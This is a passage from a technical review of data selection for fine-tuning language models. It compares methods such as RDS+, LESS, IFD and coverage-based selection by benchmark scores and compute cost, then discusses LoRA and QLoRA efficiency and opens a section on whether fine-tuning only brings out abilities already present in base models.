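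The group compared nine approaches, two of which were random. One random baseline sampled the whole pool, and the other drew equally from each source as far as possible. For each of seven tests, every approach chose 10,000 examples, first from a random 200,000 of the pool and then from all of it. The group fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each subset. Average scores across the tests were:

| Approach | What it keeps | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
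|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any examples | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced | Equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Top-PPL | Examples with the highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Mid-PPL | Examples with a middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | Examples whose instruction helps least | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Embed (NV) | Texts similar to the target | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Embed (GTR) | Texts similar to the target | 42.1 | 46.4 |
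| LESS | Examples with gradients like the target's | 44.2 | – |
| RDS+ | Examples the base model represents like the target | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Of the six methods tested on both pools, only RDS+ and Embed (GTR) did better with the larger one. The other four did worse, although the larger pool contained everything in the smaller one and much more. The group did not run LESS on the larger pool because that would have meant calculating gradients for 5.8 million examples three times.

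RDS+ uses the numbers that a base model computes internally as it reads. For each token, the final layer produces a vector called a hidden state, which depends on that token and the ones before it. RDS+ averages these vectors over an example, giving the token in position i the weight

wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

where L is the number of tokens. In a three-token text the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens count for more because their hidden states reflect more of the text.

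The program then computes the cosine similarity between each example in the pool and each example of the target task. It cycles through the target examples, each time taking the most similar pool example that it has not already taken, so that no single target example fills the subset with its own matches. With the eight target examples for GSM8K, a subset of 10,000 contains 1,250 matches for each.

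The average conceals large differences between tests. These scores come from the full pool:

| Approach | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | SQuAD | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.9 | 42.1 | 17.4 | 83.6 | 15.1 |
| IFD | 41.9 | 37.9 | 13.0 | 46.6 | 44.6 |
| RDS+ | 47.5 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 88.5 | 53.5 |

GSM8K and AlpacaEval account for about four-fifths of RDS+'s lead over random selection. On MMLU and BBH, RDS+ is less than a point ahead. The AlpacaEval scores are win rates without a length correction, but RDS+ still leads by 5 points on the other six tests.

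IFD's win rate on AlpacaEval was nearly three times the random baseline's, but it scored 37 points below that baseline on SQuAD, where the correct answers are short passages from Wikipedia articles. Ivison and colleagues link the AlpacaEval result to IFD's tendency to select data derived from GPT models. Such data may also have hurt it on SQuAD, where answers are scored by the words they share with a short reference, so full, chatty answers score lower.

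The group had chosen the details of RDS+ by comparing variants on the same tests, using the smaller pool, so its score of 46.4 is probably a little inflated. Most of the variants scored within 1.3 points of one another, so this cannot explain the whole lead. Each selection result comes from a single training run, while the random scores are averages of three runs.

### One dataset for several tasks

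Developers usually want one model that can do many things, so the group had each method choose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests, the size of the training set the Tülu 2 developers had put together by hand. RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 49.5 for the hand-made set and 47.5 for a balanced random subset. Embed (GTR) reached 48.0. The other methods did worse than the balanced random subset, and IFD came last with 35.7.

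RDS+ also worked with a target that did not come from the tests. When the group used prompts from Arena-Hard instead, the average was 50.4. But this did not carry over to a second pool, the 4.8 million examples behind Tülu 3, a later model from the same developers. Here they selected 939,000 examples and trained Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| RDS+ with examples of the tests | 76.1 |
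| Random, balanced | 74.7 |
| Random | 74.6 |
| The developers' own selection | 73.3 |
| RDS+ with Arena-Hard prompts | 67.3 |

RDS+ still beat random selection when it had the right target examples, but by only 1.4 points, and it trailed by more than 7 points when it had the wrong ones. Both random subsets also beat the official Tülu 3 mixture, so expert curation had no advantage on these seven tests.

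### When the extra computing pays off

RDS+ has to score the entire pool before training starts. Ivison and colleagues estimate that a model with N parameters uses 6N operations per token for training and 2N for scoring. By their formulas, scoring an example takes a third as much compute as training on it for two epochs, so scoring 5.8 million examples takes about as much as training on 1.9 million.

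Selecting 10,000 examples with RDS+ takes nearly 200 times as much computing as training on them. The same total computing could train a model on almost two million random examples instead. Selecting and training on 326,000 examples takes as much computing as training on about 2.3 million random ones. The group found that from around this size upward, RDS+ produced better models than random selection for the same amount of computing.

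Training on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+, about 6% of the pool, worked as well as training on the whole pool, and training on more than a million selected examples worked better. A smaller model can also be used to select the examples. In a test on eight models of up to 70 billion parameters, subsets chosen with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave an average score of 61.9, compared with 63.0 for subsets chosen with Llama 2 7B.

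### Coverage

Difficulty scores might fail because the hardest examples are too similar. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested this explanation by measuring coverage, or how well a subset represents all the kinds of example in its pool. They first compared five difficulty scores with random selection, using each method to choose between 1% and 75% of the examples in three sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Some of the scores measure how uncertain the model is about an answer, and others measure how much its predictions or gradients change during training.

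The best difficulty score depended on the dataset, while random selection was competitive everywhere and often won. To measure coverage, the group turned each example into a vector using the model's hidden states and sorted the vectors into clusters. They then compared P, the share of the full dataset in each cluster, with Q, the share of the subset. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

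JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), with KL(P, M) = Σ P(j) × log[P(j)/M(j)]

M is the average of P and Q, and the sum runs over all clusters j. The divergence is 0 if the subset has exactly the same mix of clusters as the full set. With two clusters of equal size, a subset selected by difficulty score that draws 90% of its examples from one cluster has a divergence of about 0.10, using natural logarithms. A random subset that splits 52 to 48 has a divergence of about 0.0002.

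Random selection had the lowest divergence for every dataset, model and subset size. Across methods and sizes, accuracy tended to be higher when divergence was lower, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90 in the six combinations of dataset and model. These figures probably overstate the effect of coverage. Larger subsets resemble the full set more closely and also tend to produce better models, so size could account for much of the correlation. Pandia and colleagues leave open whether lower divergence causes higher accuracy.

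The group ran a more direct test by choosing examples for coverage alone. They divided the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and took one at random from each. On the three question sets, this did about as well as random selection, as one would expect if a random subset already covers the data. Taking the hardest example from each cluster brought no benefit, and it hurt performance when the subset was small.

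They then tried a more varied pool, 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 data, with OLMo 2 7B as the base model:

| Test | Full pool | Method | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.2 | Coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 |
| | | Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| BBH | 48.5 | Coverage | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 |
| | | Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
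| HumanEval | 45.9 | Coverage | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| | | Random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 |

Coverage-based selection beat random selection at all five sizes on MMLU, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, but at only three of the five on BBH and HumanEval. These results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that coverage-based selection was better than every other method on this pool.

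On MMLU and BBH, training on 5% of the data worked about as well as training on all of it. But on HumanEval, which tests programming, the model trained on the full pool scored 45.9, and no model trained on a subset came within 5 points of that. A subset can therefore represent the whole pool fairly and still contain too few programming examples to teach the skill well.

### What makes a targeted method work?

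A method that matches examples to a target needs a representation, which turns each example into numbers, and an algorithm, which uses the similarities between these numbers to pick a subset. LESS and RDS+ differ in both, so comparing them directly cannot show which one matters. Nayak and colleagues tested the two separately by trying different representations with one algorithm, and then different algorithms with one representation. They selected subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples from about 198,000 in the Tülu 2 data, for five target tasks.

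Similarity to the target predicted loss on the target examples most reliably when it was measured with the gradients used by LESS. The group divided the pool into ten bands by similarity and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. With gradients, the loss rose steadily from the most similar band to the least similar, but the RDS+ vectors and an ordinary text-similarity model produced no consistent pattern.

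But a lower loss did not guarantee a better test score. In the nearest band, the text-similarity model gave a higher loss than gradients but better scores on four of the five tasks. With larger subsets, gradients did best on BBH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and TydiQA, and the RDS+ vectors did best on GSM8K.

For small subsets, the algorithm that chose training examples for each target example in turn worked best. The original LESS algorithm, which takes the top-scoring examples, did badly on three of the five tasks, possibly because most of the examples it chooses suit only a few of the target examples. For larger subsets, algorithms that try to match the target examples as a group had a modest advantage.

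The advantage over random selection generally shrank as the subsets grew, and at 10,000 examples random subsets were often as good. The rankings of the methods also changed with the pool of examples. With Dolci Instruct, a newer collection, the RDS+ vectors and the text-similarity model matched or beat gradients on three tasks, and no algorithm was best throughout.

Nayak and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the shrinking advantage. Under certain assumptions, the most that an ideal subset of B examples can gain over a random one is proportional to the sum of four terms. Two terms shrink as B grows, the slower one in proportion to B^(−1/d), where d is the representation's dimension. The other two measure the distances from the target to the whole pool and to the ideal subset.

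This bound is only a limited explanation of the results. The gradient vectors have 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 examples to 10,000 would shrink the slower term by less than 0.04%, while the gap in the experiments closed much faster. The group points out that the effective number of dimensions may be far lower, which would make the term shrink faster. The proof also assumes that the loss has a simple bowl shape, which is not true of language models. The term for the distance between pool and target is more useful in practice. If the pool already resembles the target, a random subset will too, so a selection method can improve little.

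The group also compared the fine-tuned models with the base model, which many papers on selection leave out. The base version of Qwen3 4B scored higher on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on any of the subsets.

### New methods that report clear gains

Some recent methods report large gains on Alpaca-type pools. Li and colleagues, whose tests showed three methods beating the full pool but losing to random selection, propose choosing instructions to which the model gives very different answers. They call this answer divergence. The model answers each instruction five times, with a setting that makes its choice of words more random, and a program turns each answer into a vector of length 1. If the average of the five vectors is μ, the spread is

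D = 1 − |μ|²

Five nearly identical answers have an average vector of length close to 1, so D is close to 0. A second quantity, I, is the share of the variation outside its main direction, and it is low if the answers differ in only one way. An instruction's score is (1 − λ)D + λI, and λ = 0.4 gave the best results. To keep the subset varied, the program sorts the pool into 1,000 clusters and takes the top-scoring examples from each, in proportion to the cluster's size.

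The group chose 10,000 examples from each of three pools and trained two models that were already instruction-tuned. The scores are averages over the same six benchmarks as before and over five training runs, and no LLM judge took part:

| Pool | Model | Full pool | Random | IFD | Answer divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, 52,000 | Llama 3 8B | 47.15 | 46.06 | 48.92 | 50.85 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.02 | 66.76 | 67.24 | 69.06 |
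| WizardLM, 70,000 | Llama 3 8B | 49.55 | 48.03 | 50.19 | 51.73 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 63.30 | 64.74 | 64.13 | 67.64 |
| Worked reasoning, 100,000 | Llama 3 8B | 40.22 | 38.65 | 44.30 | 45.11 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 59.42 | 60.13 | 61.84 | 62.71 |

Selecting examples by answer divergence beat random selection in all six settings, by 2.3 to 6.5 points. This is good evidence that selection can work on pools of this kind. The ranking also seems informative, because training on the 10,000 lowest-ranked Alpaca-GPT4 examples gave Llama 3 a score of only 37.93.

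However, the method is sensitive to its settings. With Llama 3 on Alpaca-GPT4, using 200, 500 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000 lowered the score from 50.85 to between 45.2 and 46.2, about the same as random selection. Using either D or I alone gave less than 44. These checks used the same benchmarks as the reported results, so the gain with Llama 3 on Alpaca-GPT4 may partly come from a lucky choice of settings. The method also won on the other pools and with the other model, so luck probably doesn't explain everything.

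Han and Huang start from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They show the model a candidate example and measure how much easier it then finds the answers to related instructions. The candidates that help most become the training set, as long as they are not too similar to one another. A tenth of the Alpaca-GPT4 or WizardLM data went into each subset, and GPT-4.1-mini compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on the full set. The winning score is

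(wins − losses)/prompts + 1

so 1 means a draw overall. With Alpaca-GPT4, the method scored 1.215 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.261 for Mistral 7B. A score of 1.215 could mean, for example, winning 50% of the prompts, losing 28.5% and tying the rest.

In these results, the judge rated the subset above the full data, but the main comparisons include no random subset. Other results in the paper suggest that a random subset might have done well too. Mistral 7B scored 18.7 on GSM8K after training on all of Alpaca-GPT4, and between 26.8 and 28.5 after training on a tenth of it, depending on which of five methods selected the examples. Because all five methods produced nearly the same large gain, the smaller size of the training set is a more likely cause than the selection methods.

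The paper adds to the doubts about selecting data by difficulty. The tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 with the highest IFD scores shared 10.1% of its entries with the tenth that helped most as examples, about what chance would produce.

### Why the studies disagree

IFD beat random selection in five of the six settings Li and colleagues tested, but lost in all four that Xia and colleagues tested and, on average, in both pools that Ivison and colleagues used. The method was the same, so the difference must come from the data, the models or the tests.

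Pool size is one likely reason, because a larger pool contains more bad examples that a flawed score can rank highly. Suppose that one example in 500 is garbled in a way that earns a very high difficulty score. A pool of 50,000 contains 100 of these, which would make up 1% of a subset of the 10,000 highest-scoring examples. A pool of 5 million contains 10,000, enough to fill the whole subset. This would explain why the methods based on loss got worse when they had more examples to choose from.

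A larger pool gives methods that compare examples with a target closer matches to choose from. The studies by Ivison and colleagues and by Nayak and colleagues share four tests: BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval and TydiQA. On these, RDS+ beat random selection by about 2 points when choosing from a pool of 200,000 examples and by about 6 when choosing from 5.8 million. The small lead with the smaller pool fits the finding that targeted methods have little advantage once they choose as many as 10,000 examples from a pool of that size.

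The benefit of selection also depends on the mix and quality of the pool. A random subset of the Tülu 2 pool consists almost entirely of FLAN and Open Orca examples, so a method that finds the few thousand relevant conversations or mathematics problems can do much better than random selection. With subsets of 326,000 examples, drawing equally from each source closed almost half of the gap between plain random selection and RDS+. In the Tülu 3 pool, where more of the data came from sources chosen for specific skills, RDS+ was only slightly better than random selection.

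The result can also depend on the choice of test. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, IFD was one of the best methods on AlpacaEval but the worst on SQuAD. Llama 3.1 8B trained on Han and Huang's WizardLM subset beat the version trained on the full set when GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, but lost to it on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The result for the IFD subset reversed in the same way.

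## How much is saved once every cost is counted?

For a model the size of Alpaca, selecting the training data saves a little over $20 on the final training run, and the fee for rating the data probably cancels that saving. Selection makes more financial sense for larger models, or when many training runs can share one set of scores. All these sums are tiny compared with the cost of pre-training, which the developers of open base models have already paid.

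### What the published prices include

Six kinds of cost lie behind a cheap fine-tuned model, and the published figures cover only some of them:

| Cost | In Alpaca's price of under $600? | In AlpaGasus's price of $4.78? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the base model | No | No |
| Building the teacher model | Only through OpenAI's fees | No |
| Generating the examples | Yes | No |
| Scoring the examples | Not applicable | No |
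| The final training run | Yes | Yes |
| Trial runs and evaluation | No | No |

Pre-training is the largest cost. Touvron and colleagues report 82,432 processor-hours on A100s for LLaMA 7B and 135,168 for the 13B version. Chen and colleagues priced their training at $40.96 an hour for eight A100s, or $5.12 per processor-hour. At that rate, pre-training LLaMA 7B would cost about $420,000, roughly 700 times the cost of Alpaca. Meta's next 7B model took more than twice as many processor-hours, 184,320, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

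The same paper argues that other companies do not have to repeat this work, because Meta released the models. A developer deciding whether to fine-tune an open model can reasonably leave out pre-training, since it has already been done. But even if a thousand groups fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and the pre-training time were divided equally among them, each group's share would be 82 processor-hours, more than three times the 24 that Stanford used to train Alpaca.

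The teacher model, text-davinci-003, also took a lot of computing to develop. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pre-train GPT-3, an earlier model in the same line, which is roughly eight times as much as LLaMA 7B needed. The Stanford group contributed to OpenAI's development costs only through the fees it paid for the examples.

Trial runs are harder to count because few papers report them. Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the LLaMA models used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the final runs for the four released models used 777. They do not break down the rest, but trial runs probably account for much of it. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) lists 67 megawatt-hours for an unreleased 7B model trained for internal experiments, compared with 157 for the released OLMo 2 7B.

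### What AlpaGasus saved

Chen and colleagues compared the cost of training on all the Alpaca data with the cost of training on their filtered set:

| Model | Examples | A100s | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 52,002 | 4 | 80 minutes | $27.31 |
| 7B | 9,229 | 4 | 14 minutes | $4.78 |
| 13B | 52,002 | 8 | 5.5 hours | $225.28 |
| 13B | 9,229 | 8 | 1 hour | $40.96 |

The filter cut the number of examples by a factor of 5.6 and training time by about as much. Any 9,229 examples of similar length would have saved as much time, including the random ones used as a baseline. The rating step was therefore worth its cost only if it produced a better model than random selection did.

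The figures cover only the rent for processors on Amazon's cloud, so they leave out the cost of rating the examples with ChatGPT. The rating prompt has about 120 tokens, the average Alpaca example adds 84, and ChatGPT's published explanations are about 80 tokens long. Each rating therefore takes about 280 tokens, and the whole dataset about 15 million. OpenAI charged $0.002 per 1,000 tokens for the ChatGPT model in spring 2023 and cut the price of input tokens to $0.0015 in June. At those prices, rating all 52,002 examples would have cost roughly $24 to $29.

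At 7B, the shorter training run saved $22.53, slightly less than the estimated rating fee, so a developer who wanted only that model would have spent less by training on everything. At 13B, the saving was $184.32, at least six times the fee. Chen and colleagues also spread the fee over several models by using the same ratings for both sizes and for LLaMA 2, but they paid for separate ratings when they tried helpfulness as the criterion, Claude 2 as the rater, and other datasets.

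Evaluation also costs money. Comparing two models on 730 prompts, with each pair of answers judged in both orders, takes 1,460 judgments. Dubois and colleagues paid $12 per thousand automated judgments in AlpacaFarm. At that rate, the evaluation would cost about $18, more than three times as much as training AlpaGasus 7B.

The training set-up can affect training time almost as much as the amount of data does. Chen and colleagues trained the full 7B Alpaca in 5.3 processor-hours, compared with Stanford's 24, although both groups used A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory, three epochs and 128 examples per update. This 4.5-fold difference is nearly as large as the reduction from discarding 82% of the examples. Neither group explains it, but software differences are a likely cause.

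### Counting operations

Prices change, so researchers often compare methods by the number of arithmetic operations they need. Ivison and colleagues used figures of 2N operations per token for scoring and 6N for training, where N is the number of parameters in the model. Scoring needs only a forward pass, in which the model reads the token and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

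Suppose a pool has T tokens and all its examples are equally long. Training on the whole pool for E epochs takes 6NTE operations. A developer who instead scores every example once with the same model, then trains on a share f of the pool, uses 2NT + 6NTEf. Compared with full training, the cost is

(2NT + 6NTEf) / 6NTE = f + 1/(3E)

With three epochs and AlpaGasus's share of 17.75%, the totals are:

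| Plan | Scoring | Training | Total | Share of full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 0 | 18.0 NT | 18.0 NT | 100% |
| Score, then train on the best 17.75% | 2.0 NT | 3.2 NT | 5.2 NT | 29% |
| Train on a random 17.75% | 0 | 3.2 NT | 3.2 NT | 17.75% |

Selection still uses 71% less compute than training on the full dataset, but 63% more than training on a random subset of the same size. That is enough compute to train on about 15,000 random Alpaca examples, so a comparison at equal compute should set the 9,229 selected examples against 15,000 random ones. With only one epoch of training, the scoring pass is a larger share of the total, and selection uses 51% as much compute as full training.

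The example applies to methods in which the model scores its own training data. AlpaGasus instead used ChatGPT, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, and had it write an explanation for each score.

Other methods need more than one forward pass. IFD runs the model on each answer twice, with and without its instruction. On data with Alpaca's average lengths, this takes about 3.5NT operations, roughly four times as many as training on the top 5% for three epochs. Some of the difficulty scores that Pandia and colleagues tested are based on how a model's predictions change while it trains on the full dataset. One score, pointwise V-usable information, requires two fine-tuned models, one trained on the full examples and the other on the answers alone. These scores cannot save computing on a first run, because the developer has to train on the full dataset before selecting anything.

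The number of examples can also be a poor guide to how much computation training takes. LIMA trains on only 1,000 examples, but they are long, and it repeats them for up to 15 epochs. A complete run processes about 11 million tokens, compared with 13 million for Alpaca's three epochs on 52,002 examples.

### When expensive selection pays

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, tested whether data selection is worth the compute it uses when scoring and training share one budget. Their pool contained about 270,000 examples (95.7 million tokens) from FLAN, Dolly, Open Assistant and a set of worked solutions. They trained on the full pool and on subsets chosen by each selection method, which contained from 2.5% to 50% of the tokens. They fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for one epoch each, and tested them on MMLU, BBH and IFEval. The reported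 scores are averages of three to five runs.

Besides random selection, they compared four kinds of method, all of which look for examples suited to a target task:

- **BM25** counts the words an example shares with the target examples, giving more weight to rare words.
- **Embed** uses a text model with 220 million parameters to measure similarity to the target.
- **PPL** scores each example by its perplexity, a measure based on the loss, and keeps the examples with the highest or the middling scores.
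- **LESS** compares the gradients of the training examples with those of the target.

A 7B model did the scoring for PPL and LESS, whatever the size of the model being trained. The percentages here follow from the paper's operation counts:

| Method | Operations for selection | Share of one full epoch, 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1 × 10⁸ | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Embed | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
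| PPL | 1.53 × 10¹⁸ | 34% | 18% | 3% |
| LESS | 8.27 × 10¹⁸ | 184% | 98% | 17% |

When the compute budget covered only training, LESS consistently gave the best results, and PPL came closest to it. When the budget also covered selection, BM25 and Embed did better at 7B and 13B. Running LESS for a 7B model takes almost twice as much compute as training on the whole pool for one epoch. At 70B, PPL and LESS overtook BM25 and Embed because a 7B model could select the data, so selection took less compute relative to training.

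To estimate where the change happens, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to each method's results:

P(k) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) × (1 − exp(−λ × C(k)/C_full))

P(k) is the test score after training on k examples, P₀ the score before training, and P_max the highest score the method can reach. C(k) is the compute used to select the examples and train on them, and C_full is the compute used for the full dataset. The constant λ measures how quickly a method's score rises with compute. Using a tenth of C_full brings 39% of the possible gain when λ = 5 and 63% when λ = 10.

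They conclude from these curves that PPL becomes worthwhile when the model being trained is about 5 times as large as the one doing the scoring, and LESS when it is about 10 times as large. The 70B results directly support the ratio for LESS. The ratio for PPL corresponds to a model of about 35 billion parameters, a size they did not train.

The formula is more a convenient summary than an explanation. Taken literally, it predicts a higher test score as soon as a developer has used computing to score the data, before any training. It also starts by assuming that all methods reach the same test score after a full epoch, so selection can save computing but never produce a better model. Yin and Rush relaxed this assumption when fitting the curves. In the original LESS experiments, training on 5% of the pool beat training on the whole pool in five of nine comparisons, so a developer might accept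 using more computing to get a better result.

Ivison and colleagues object that Yin and Rush used a small pool, selected data for one task at a time and trained for only one epoch, which is unusual in instruction tuning. The number of epochs matters a lot because the pool is scored only once, however long training runs. With four epochs, as in the original LESS experiments, selecting data for a 7B model takes 46% as much compute as training on the whole pool. Training on the selected 5% brings the total for LESS to 51%, about ten times the compute needed to train on a random 5%. On their much larger pool, Ivison and colleagues found that the benefit of their own method, RDS+, made up for the compute spent on selection when it selected around 326,000 examples or more.

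### Using the same scores many times

Developers can defend selection that takes a lot of compute by pointing out that one scoring pass serves many later runs. This is a strong argument for LESS, in which nearly all the work goes into calculating gradients for the pool. For a new target task, the program only needs to calculate gradients for a few dozen or a few hundred target examples, then compare them with the stored gradients, which takes less than a minute. The stored gradients fill only 17.7 gigabytes.

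Yin and Rush calculated how many tasks would have to share the cost before LESS matched or beat the best results available for the same computing:

| Test | 7B: matches at | 7B: beats at | 13B: matches at | 13B: beats at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 5 tasks | 10 tasks |
| BBH | 10 tasks | – | 5 tasks | 10 tasks |
| IFEval | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 2 tasks | 5 tasks |

A company that makes specialised models for dozens of customers could easily reach these numbers, but a research group that wants one assistant could not. Reuse also depends on the kind of score. Ratings of answer quality, such as ChatGPT's, do not depend on the base model, so anyone can use a published list of selected examples to train a new one. IFD scores and LESS gradients come from a particular model and may work less well for its successors. Ivison and colleagues suggest that reusing existing vectors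 could also reduce the computation RDS+ needs.

*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) introduces CADS, a method that searches for the number and choice of examples that give the best validation accuracy within a fixed number of training steps. Most methods leave the number of examples to the developer. But judging a candidate subset means training a model on it, so the search itself also uses compute.

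### Training fewer parameters

Another way to save is to train fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains only a small set of added ones.

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA replaces W with

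W + BA

where B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. B starts out filled with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

In LLaMA 7B, a typical matrix in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

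- Full fine-tuning trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters in this matrix.
- LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Adapting two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers means training 4.2 million parameters, about 0.06% of the model.

The main benefit of LoRA is lower memory use. In full fine-tuning of a 7B model, gradients and running averages take up three-quarters of the 112 gigabytes of memory needed. LoRA stores them only for the added parameters. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file with the trained parameters from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would fit in about 354 gigabytes, since they can all share the original model. Training was also faster, at 43.1 tokens per second on each processor instead of 32.5.

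*Alpaca-LoRA*, a public software project, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to reproduce Alpaca in under five hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Stanford had used eight data-centre processors. The project describes its model as similar in quality to text-davinci-003.

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, reduced memory use further by compressing the fixed parameters to 4 bits each. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so they spaced these values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that trained parameters usually follow. The program converts the parameters back to 16 bits for each calculation, so the method saves memory but does not reduce the arithmetic. The memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which can fit on one professional graphics card.

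For the smaller LLaMA 7B, the added LoRA parameters took only 26 megabytes of memory, compared with 5,048 for the compressed base model. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of financial language models, measured how compression affected memory use over the full training process. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with a LoRA rank of 8 took 30.9 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 11.4 at 8 bits and 8.3 at 4 bits.

Dettmers and colleagues trained their best model, Guanaco 65B, in 24 hours on one GPU. They report that it reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on the Vicuna questions, but this kind of ratio makes gaps look small, and they warn that such chatbot benchmarks are not trustworthy. Trial runs also added to the cost of their study. Each run was cheap, but the group fine-tuned more than 1,000 models.

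### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues added LoRA only to the attention layers. When Dettmers and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on the Alpaca data this way, they could not match full fine-tuning. They matched it after adding LoRA to all the main weight matrices in every layer. Changing LoRA's rank made no difference.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines Lab, made the comparison more thoroughly. The group trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instructions from Tülu 3 and reasoning traces from OpenThoughts3, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate in every setting so that a poor choice would not disadvantage either method.

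LoRA matched full fine-tuning when it was applied to all layers and added enough parameters to store what the model learns from the training set. Covering the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters, was especially important. With a low rank, which adds fewer parameters, the loss at first fell as quickly as in full fine-tuning, then more slowly once the added parameters could store no more. The choice of layers mattered even when the number of added parameters was similar. On Llama 3.1 8B, 250 million added parameters in the attention layers did worse than 240 million in the feed-forward layers.

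LoRA's best learning rate was also about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a developer who reuses the full fine-tuning rate could wrongly conclude that LoRA does not work. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's with large batches, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this weakness may matter little in practice.

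Rough figures from the article suggest that capacity is rarely a problem for small datasets. A network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising typical training text takes about 1 bit per token, so the Alpaca set would need about 4.4 million bits. Even with a rank of 1, LoRA on all layers of an 8-billion-parameter model adds 3 million parameters, enough for 6 million bits. This fits the finding that rank made no difference on the Alpaca data. If DeepSeek's 800,000 samples averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would need about 400 million parameters, or a rank of around 150. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because a model can learn from its training data without memorising it, and the 2-bit figure applies after very long training.

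LoRA saves arithmetic as well as memory. For an n-by-n weight matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3n² multiplications per token, including n² to calculate the matrix's gradient. LoRA skips those n² multiplications but adds 6nr for its two thin matrices, where r is their rank. With n = 4,096, LoRA takes 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 79% as many at rank 256. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results with the company's training software, gives the figure as about 67%.

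Data selection saves a smaller share of compute when training itself takes less, because scoring still takes a full forward pass. With LoRA at a low rank, training takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N. In the earlier example with three epochs, scoring the pool and training on 17.75% of it would then take 34% as much compute as training on everything, up from 29%. It would take 94% more compute than training on a random subset of the same size, up from 63%.

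For supervised fine-tuning, the article compares LoRA with full fine-tuning by loss, which does not always track the quality of a model's answers. The company chose loss because it gives clean, general results across many training runs. In its reinforcement learning experiments, which measured the share of mathematics problems solved, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

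## Does fine-tuning only bring out what the base model already has?

Fine-tuning mostly brings out an assistant's manner that the base model already has. Researchers have gotten base models to answer requests by using a prompt with three examples, training data that contains no requests, or three hand-written rules. Skills such as mathematics are harder to classify. Some base models can score well on school-level problems with very little added information, yet scores keep rising as the training set grows. Whether that rise counts as bringing out an ability or teaching one depends on definitions that are not specified in the original hypothesis.

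### What the hypothesis predicts

Zhou and colleagues proposed in the LIMA paper that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". In their account, alignment, which covers instruction training and any preference training after it, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text comes in many formats, including forum arguments, exam papers and encyclopedia articles. On this view, a base model can already write a good answer, and fine-tuning makes it use the format of a helpful reply.

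Zhou and colleagues inferred from this that a rather small set of examples should be enough. If fine-tuning adds little, changing a few parameters should also achieve most of its effect, and a well-written prompt might do so without changing any.

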